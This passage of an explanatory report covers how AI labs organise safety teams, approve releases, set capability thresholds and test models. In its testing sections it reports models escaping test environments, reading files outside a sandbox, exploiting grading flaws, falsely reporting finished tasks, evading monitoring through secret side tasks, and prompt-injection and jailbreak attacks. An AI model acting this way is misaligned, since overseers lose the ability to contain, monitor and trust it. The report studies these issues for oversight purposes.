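The Financial Times reported that those people and their staff were placed in existing teams, while OpenAI's statement described a continuing team without naming a new head. Accounts of the motive also differ. OpenAI reportedly called the change part of "streamlining" before its planned sale of shares. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman described the wider restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". It also quotes an anonymous source on staff anxiety that the company wasn't focused enough. Both motives could be true, since merging teams can save money and help people work more closely.

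When different leads assess different risks, someone has to combine their findings. A model might be fairly good at breaking into computers and fairly good at improving AI systems. The cybersecurity lead and the self-improvement lead might each reasonably conclude that the risk in their own area was acceptable. But the model might break into a data centre and use its computers to train a stronger version of itself, and neither lead would necessarily be responsible for considering that possibility.

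According to OpenAI, Jain is in a position to do so. But Jain also runs the rest of the safety organisation, whereas a head of preparedness could work full time on catastrophic risk. If the July reporting lines still held in August, Jain's manager was responsible for research as well as safety. OpenAI's claim that the team survived is therefore compatible with its critics' claim that work on catastrophic risk lost its only full-time leader.

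### What safety and ethics staff have told researchers

Interviews with practitioners help explain why a team's position on an organisation chart can be misleading. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. They commonly described companies that acted after bad publicity or pressure from regulators, and that left it unclear who was accountable. Many did responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs, and their performance measures often ignored it. At a related workshop, participants stressed the importance of being able to veto an AI system.

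For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) spoke to about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers had little authority to make product teams cooperate. They struggled to get attention when a launch was near, and found it hard to express ethical problems in terms of the numerical targets that companies reward. They also lost the knowledge and personal relationships their influence depended on because of frequent reorganisations. Raising a concern could therefore be personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

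Engineers outside ethics teams face similar limits. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 115 people who worked on software and interviews with 21. Many had ethical concerns about their work, but fear of losing income or the right to live in a country restricted what some could do about them, so a company that makes safety part of every engineer's job still has to protect engineers who object.

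These studies offer limited evidence for choosing between the designs. The samples were small, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more willing to talk. Most participants worked on problems such as bias and privacy rather than catastrophic risk, and the researchers did not compare how often separate and embedded teams changed a product. But the finding about reorganisations fits OpenAI's recent history. Three people led safety systems between 2024 and July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July. It also cites a Wired report that the alignment teams were in a messy reorganisation just as OpenAI's models were found to have escaped their test environments. Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, left in August after less than a year, according to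 Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. Even if the new structure is better, each change broke working relationships that a safety team needs when it has to slow a project down.

### Early influence and independent judgement

The case for embedding safety staff is strongest for work that has to happen during training. If a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is graded, researchers can change the grading while training continues. A team that receives the finished model may have to add a filter or ask for expensive retraining. Embedded staff also know which results are surprising and which tests the researchers quietly dropped, which a separate team learns only if someone tells them.

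OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the week of the merger and reported that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Safety researchers working beside the training team might have caught some of this sooner. But someone also had to decide whether the remaining misbehaviour was acceptable, and the people who had spent months building the model had good reason to want it released.

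This history includes no clear success by a separate safety team, but the idea hasn't had a fair test either. Google's Ethical AI team and Microsoft's ethics and society team each had their own leader but depended on executives with other priorities. Their failures are evidence against separate teams without authority, but much weaker evidence against a team that has a protected budget and reports directly to the board. There is also little evidence for embedding safety staff in product teams. Chen's claim that safety staff will have an earlier role is plausible, but checking it would require records of when they raised problems and what changed as a result. OpenAI could publish those records for a few models without revealing how it trained them.

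A company can embed some safety staff in product teams and keep others separate. The people who build safeguards benefit from being embedded, because they need to know the model well and influence it early. The people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough need more distance from the product team. Embedded staff can also work with a product team every day but report to a head of safety who decides their pay and promotion. This is somewhat less efficient, since each person effectively has two bosses, but it stops the product manager from ending a disagreement by reassigning the person who raised it.

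### Mixed designs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic has alignment researchers who study its models during development, and a Frontier Red Team that tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. In 2025, the red team belonged to the company's policy department, which separated it somewhat from the researchers training the models. The separation was weaker among the company's leaders. In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, so he had a leading role in research while overseeing the policy meant to restrain it. Glaese's job at OpenAI had a similar overlap.

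Google DeepMind divided the work by time horizon. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes a group that studied risks from more powerful AI and tested models for dangerous capabilities. Anca Dragan led the larger safety organisation that included both this group and the Gemini Safety team, which worked on safety training for the current Gemini models. Dragan could thus see both long-term research and the problems of models already in use, and the long-term group didn't have to justify its work by its value to the next release. A separate council of senior staff reviewed projects for safety and ethical problems.

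Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI when it closed its ethics and society team. The office writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses, while staff in the product groups apply the rules. In May 2023, Microsoft said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The others also had other work, so their managers' deadlines probably affected how much time they could spend on responsible AI.

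A former member of Microsoft's ethics and society team told Schiffer and Newton that product staff would read the central office's principles and not know how to apply them. The team had helped them apply the principles and had written rules where none existed. After Microsoft closed the team, it still had people writing principles, but fewer who could explain to engineers how to apply them to a particular feature.

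## Who can approve or stop a release

A head of safety who objects to a launch needs the support of someone who can stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their approval procedures in enough detail to show who that is. At both companies, top executives make the final decision, and a model can normally be released without a board vote.

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) called the older document the foundation of its approach. A new frontier model goes through these steps:

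1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report. It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study.
3. For a model over a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
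4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The advisory group can only recommend, and under the framework it should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. That would make it harder to launch over a safety objection, but perhaps not by much, because the group's members are senior OpenAI staff and the chief executive could still influence their careers. If leadership needed the board committee's consent and had to give written reasons to override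 the group, the decision would involve people who don't work for the chief executive.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, confirmed this to the Associated Press in November 2025 but declined to say whether the committee had ever used the power, so outsiders can't tell whether it has approved every launch.

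For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, but it doesn't promise to say publicly whether leadership followed the advisory group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of that recommendation. Under the newer framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could undermine that conclusion. For example, if the case for release depends on a filter that blocks requests for attack code, and users find a reliable way round it, the company can use the record to identify which decision to reopen.

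### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's published procedure has no equivalent of the advisory group. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, the main evidence is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report must describe the models' abilities and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the assessment and any release plans that depend on it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, but the chief executive would be in the stronger position because the officer is an employee.

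Anthropic doesn't time its Risk Reports to model releases. A model released between reports has a system card, and Anthropic publishes a further risk analysis only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant release decisions, and also interprets the policy when it is unclear.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect directors, normally receive the report and the internal criticism of it after the executives have approved it. But both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk. This makes it harder for executives to use a careless competitor as an excuse. However, the executives judge whether the argument played "a major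 role", and they could avoid the vote by giving it less weight in the report.

Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance, so many people could notice if the public version left out something important. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received the full report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing.

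### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind has several review councils, and it is harder to tell which of them decides. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, while the AGI Safety Council handles extreme risks from more powerful systems. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework named both, along with a Google-wide compliance council, as examples of bodies that could approve the response to a dangerous capability, but it didn't specify whose approval was required. The September 2025 version required a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before a model that had reached a threshold could be generally released. It left approval to "the appropriate governance function". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment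 independently of executives.

Microsoft teams must report a planned use of AI to the company's Office of Responsible AI if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office reviews the case and can set conditions. Reviewing the planned use catches problems that testing the model alone would miss, because a model that is harmless in a writing tool may be dangerous in a system that decides who gets a loan. For the most capable models, Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework gives the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Staff must first argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

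Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models by either company. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing on some users in India before the board had reviewed it. When the New York Times reported this in 2024, Microsoft at first denied it and then confirmed it. The board had the authority to refuse a release, but nothing physically stopped a product team from starting one without its approval. A company can prevent this by having its release system reject any model that lacks a recorded approval.

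At Meta, human reviewers used to carry out nearly all the privacy and safety reviews of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an instant decision and a list of requirements from an AI system, and then confirm for itself that it had met them. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still review new or complex issues. The documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. That October Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation, citing its progress with automation.

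Automation can make reviews faster and more consistent, and many small changes to an app don't need an expert. The questionnaire is the weak point because a team can't report a danger it hasn't noticed. The feature may then be classed as low-risk and never reach a person who would have recognised the problem. Former Meta employees told NPR that most product managers are not privacy experts and are judged largely on how quickly they launch products. Meta could measure the problem by having people review a random sample of the automated approvals and publishing how often they disagreed with the decision. These reviews mostly cover product features, and Meta has a separate framework for catastrophic risks from its frontier models.

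### How a capability threshold decides a case

A capability threshold is an if-then rule. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework divides hacking ability into three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, which specifies the precautions.

| Tier | What the model can do | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help similar to public sources, or some technical help with known methods of attack | No special precautions |
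| 2 (High) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Strong security during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use |
| 3 (Critical) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards |

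OpenAI sets a cut-off score in advance for each automated test. A score below the cut-off can help show that a model is below a tier, but a higher score doesn't prove that the model has reached that tier. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks and a cut-off of 60. If a model solves 25, the advisory group can normally stop there. If it solves 75, experts have to find out why, and they may still not know after weeks of work. Some solutions may have been in the model's training data, or the tasks may be much easier than attacks on real targets.

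When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence. Anyone who wants lighter precautions then has to show that they are enough. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the stricter controls by more than three weeks.

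The precautions were less clear than the table suggests. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but didn't promise a revision until 18 August, after the alarm over Astra. By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but some Astra training and testing continued under the company's strictest security rules. Whether this complied with the instruction to halt depends on whether those rules were good enough for a Critical model, which was up to OpenAI to judge.

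The "cannot rule out" approach also becomes less informative as models improve. By December 2025, OpenAI was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg brief. If every new model is in the same tier, the tier no longer helps a company decide which ones need extra caution, and the decision depends on how well the safeguards work.

Anthropic faced a similar doubt but, unlike OpenAI, didn't move its model up a level. Its policy in early 2026 had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, though Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company still did some of the extra work for models above the threshold by publishing a report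 on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models of this strength.

### Where judgment replaces a number

A numerical threshold can still leave a lot to judgment. One of the two ways to cross Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But managers also have to judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the increase in speed and whether progress is likely to accelerate further.

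In July 2026 Anthropic ruled that a steady overall pace of research does not cross the threshold, even if AI is making research much faster than it would otherwise be, as could happen if progress from other sources was slowing. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect that. This is a sensible reading of a threshold about speed, but AI systems could take over most of a company's research without crossing it in this way. The threshold is also crossed if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

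Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model over the threshold. If the executives decide that no model has crossed the threshold, this requirement doesn't apply, though the trust can still ask for a review.

Numerical limits make it easier to see when a company has broken its own rules. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, arguing that short deadlines led to rushed work. It also dropped a requirement for a specific safety margin between a model's abilities and the next threshold, because nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. Anthropic now asks for "a strong argument" that a model is safe. That standard suits a field in which tests go out of date within months, but outsiders can't check it the way they can check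 a deadline.

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal and was still writing the framework to put this into practice. The requirement would add an approval during training, when a refusal is less disruptive than it is just before launch.

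### Anthropic's policy change and the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, removed it. In an analysis of the new version, GovAI identified several other changes:

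- Protecting models from theft by powerful states went from a commitment by Anthropic to a recommendation for the whole industry.
- Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models.
- The policy no longer covered nuclear and radiological weapons or mentioned hacking, which had been under assessment but was never a formal category.
- Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

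Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Its framework omitted hacking, which helps explain why the framework didn't require the restrictions on Mythos Preview six weeks later.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. Its main argument was that stopping alone could help careless rivals, which is a collective action problem. It also argued that the old policy gave the company a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that no one could yet achieve the highest level of security against theft.

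The old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. From 2024, a footnote let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. The starting point is what changed in 2026. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could relax because of competitors. It now begins with more modest ones and promises to strengthen them in certain situations:

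| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

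None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic deliberately left out such a requirement. It says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, but it has not promised to. That situation is also the most likely one, because several companies are releasing similar models within weeks of one another.

GovAI's analysts worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while acknowledging high risk in a Risk Report and defending the release would attract much less attention. They also expected other companies to use the change as an excuse. Even so, they came to view the new policy more favourably, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would break or explain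 away. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, accusing the industry of moving the goalposts, and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

The collective action argument is a reasonable defence of refusing to stop alone, but a poor defence of the policy's other omissions. GovAI's analysts suggested that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. A board vote might take a few days and would not let a competitor get ahead.

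OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, but they still permit a large drop in protection. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI could go down to 60% and still be the more protective of the two, so only its own judgment about overall risk would prevent the drop.

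Google DeepMind presents the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the industry, arguing that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Meta's 2025 framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a competitor's model already posed might not count. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

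### Two comparisons of the companies

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave a supporting quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing new practices. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Besides the seven zeros for internal audit, the researchers found few board risk committees. Banks have had both for decades, so it is hard to blame these gaps on the novelty of AI.

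The scores cover only written commitments, so a company with an excellent framework would score well even if it ignored that framework. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% applies to a framework that Anthropic has since replaced.

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index covers more than the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

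| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

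Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+. A few slightly higher marks from individual reviewers would have kept it at a C+. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much too large to explain by small differences in marking, but it may partly reflect how much they publish, because the institute can't verify what companies claim or see what they keep private. None of the bottom three answered the institute's survey.

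Anthropic came first in both comparisons, but the two aren't fully independent. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, and the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the grades on safety frameworks. The institute's reviewers did their own scoring and also considered matters the earlier study left out, such as how companies treat whistleblowers and what their leaders say in public.

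## How models are tested before release

The executives who approve a release rely on test results that come mostly from their own company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, describes a full test programme in more than 200 pages. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos permits more of that work, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and hired or invited outsiders to run the rest. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, after a similar test programme.

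### Automated tests and a model's full ability

Testing usually starts with automated evaluations, which are cheap enough to repeat on many snapshots of a model. The model works through a fixed set of problems, often with tools such as a command line, and a program marks the results. Developers treat a score as a warning if it exceeds a preset cut-off or jumps above the trend of earlier models. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5.1 equalled or beat Mythos 5, released in June, and easily beat Opus 5, released in July, on almost every test reported. Anthropic also found that the model was speeding up the company's AI research in line with the existing trend and remained well below the level of its human researchers.

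A high test score can look more alarming than it is. Before Mythos Preview came out in April, Anthropic gave it a virology test that used images as well as text. The model scored 0.574 and human experts 0.221, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the model's system card. Besides knowledge, growing a virus takes equipment, practical skill and the ability to notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

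A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a model solves a problem without cheating, testers know it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time it was given.

Testers try to draw out as much of a model's ability as possible, which they call elicitation. They use the helpful-only version of the model, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability, and they improve the instructions, add tools and allow more attempts. Extra attempts alone can make a large difference, since a model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If a small change like this raises the score a lot, the earlier score was probably far below the model's limit. Even a thorough effort lasts only days or weeks, while users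 will have months to find better methods.

In June, METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks. It couldn't, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound from testing alone. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. These weaknesses are good reasons for doubt, but they don't establish a measured limit.

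### Red teaming and trials with people

An automated test contains only the problems somebody thought to include, but expert red teamers can follow up a strange answer, combine several weaknesses and change tactics when an approach fails. If they find a method that reliably gets dangerous help from the model, that is a serious warning. During outside tests of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but it gives little idea of how often users will run into it. Even if a few experts find nothing in a week of testing, thousands of users may later find a weakness.

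An uplift trial measures how much a model would help a beginner, which experts' results don't show because experts already know a great deal. In the cleanest design, researchers randomly assign novices to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone, and set both groups the same task. A large advantage for the group with the model is a warning sign.

Trials can also compare models. In a virology trial, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The drop to 4.3 looks like real progress, but people using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using its predecessor, which suggests that chance or differences between participants could move the average by a full point.

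For version 5.2, Anthropic ran a trial with teams that included experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In another about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report in this or earlier trials had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overrated the novelty of small variations and misjudged which technical details mattered.

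The sample was small, so the 81% figure (13 out of 16) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 95%. The participants were also guessing what they could have done alone, which is less reliable than watching a similar group try.

### Why a proxy doesn't settle a threshold

To test whether a model can help a team build a biological weapon, testers use a proxy, a safer task that needs some of the same skills, because the most direct test, letting a team try, would be irresponsible. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", that it had not reached CB-2.

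The reports in the 5.2 trial scored 3 or less out of 10 for feasibility. These scores don't prove that the model had not reached CB-2, because a team with a year instead of 16 hours might correct the mistakes that lowered its scores. A score of 8 wouldn't have proved that the model had reached CB-2 either, because a plan that impresses graders may fail in a laboratory.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 for version 5.2 but fairly asked what score would have changed it. A threshold set in advance would still rest on an imperfect proxy, but it would stop the company from changing the threshold after seeing the results. MCNAIR independently reviewed the same decision for Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that it depended on human-intensive evaluations. These are slow and expensive, so a company can't easily repeat them with a larger sample for each new model.

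Tests of AI research ability have the same problem. METR (2026) said that its September tests of Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Its observations dated from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concerned a snapshot of the model.

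According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in a separate assessment that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore objected to Anthropic's decision that version 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research. That threshold is a doubling of the overall pace of progress, which can stay steady even while AI makes researchers much more productive, so a factor of 1.9 isn't necessarily close to it.

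### Tests of the safeguards

Testers check safeguards on the product that customers will get. For Fable, this includes classifiers, which are programs that inspect requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Testers measure how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones the classifiers block. The main warning sign is a way around the safeguards, called a jailbreak, that works for many harmful requests and takes little skill to use. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

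A low success rate for attackers isn't always reassuring, because they can try again. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing agency's reading of the June system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for such attacks on coding work, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If every attempt had an independent 0.41% chance, an attacker who tried 200 times would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some defences hold against every variation of an attack, while others fail quickly once someone finds a variation that works.

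Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless sessions than dangerous ones. If 100 of a million sessions are dangerous, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 99 dangerous sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it deliberately set the safeguards to be cautious, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much legitimate work. It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. Because a company may loosen its safeguards within weeks of a pre-release test, any large change calls for a new test.

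Safeguards can also create weaknesses. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the system can pass it to an older, weaker model instead of refusing it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the 5.1 system card, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on this fallback model, so testers who attacked only the new model would have missed them all. The post also reports that safeguards against hacking lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by about five points, even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

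### Tests of how a model behaves

Companies test a model's behaviour separately from its abilities, because a model that can deceive people may rarely do so. In a typical automated audit, one AI system plays the user and invents situations that might lead the model to lie, exceed its permissions or help with a crime. Another system scores the transcript. Anthropic used about 30 measures and 2,300 sessions for Mythos Preview, according to *Overview*, from the same online summary as *Section 2*. A warning sign may be a higher rate of bad behaviour than in earlier models or a single very serious case.

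Averaged across dozens of measures, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to help people misuse it and more likely to believe unverifiable claims that it had permission for something. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely report that it had finished a task. An average can hide changes in opposite directions, and the worst of them may matter more than the average.

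An audit can't cover situations that its designers didn't imagine, and it may miss behaviour that the model conceals. Mythos 5.1 was among the best of Anthropic's models at controlling the text of its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Although the audit was mostly favourable, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It did so because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests.

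### Limited release

In the final stage, a small number of people use the model for real work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group in June, and some customers ran their own tests of Fable 5 before its launch. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers used version 5.2 for large software migrations. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

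During a limited release, the company watches for complaints, blocked work, attempted misuse and actions that the user did not authorise. A new kind of failure is a reason to stop widening access, even if only one user has reported it. Limited release uncovers problems that invented scenarios miss, but the early users are usually few, skilled and cooperative. They have little reason to attack the model and would lose access for misusing it, so the trial is a poor test of how criminals would behave. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 100,000.

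### What a clean result proves

Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent test conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^1,000. That is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%, and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When no test fails, this bound is approximately three divided by the number of tests.

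The table applies it to a service with 100 million conversations a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 100 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true rate could be much lower or even zero. But 1,000 clean conversations aren't enough for the company to distinguish zero failures a day from 300,000. If it sees one failure in the 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 0.47%. Even if all 2,300 audit sessions for Mythos Preview had been clean, they would have lowered the limit only to about 0.13%.

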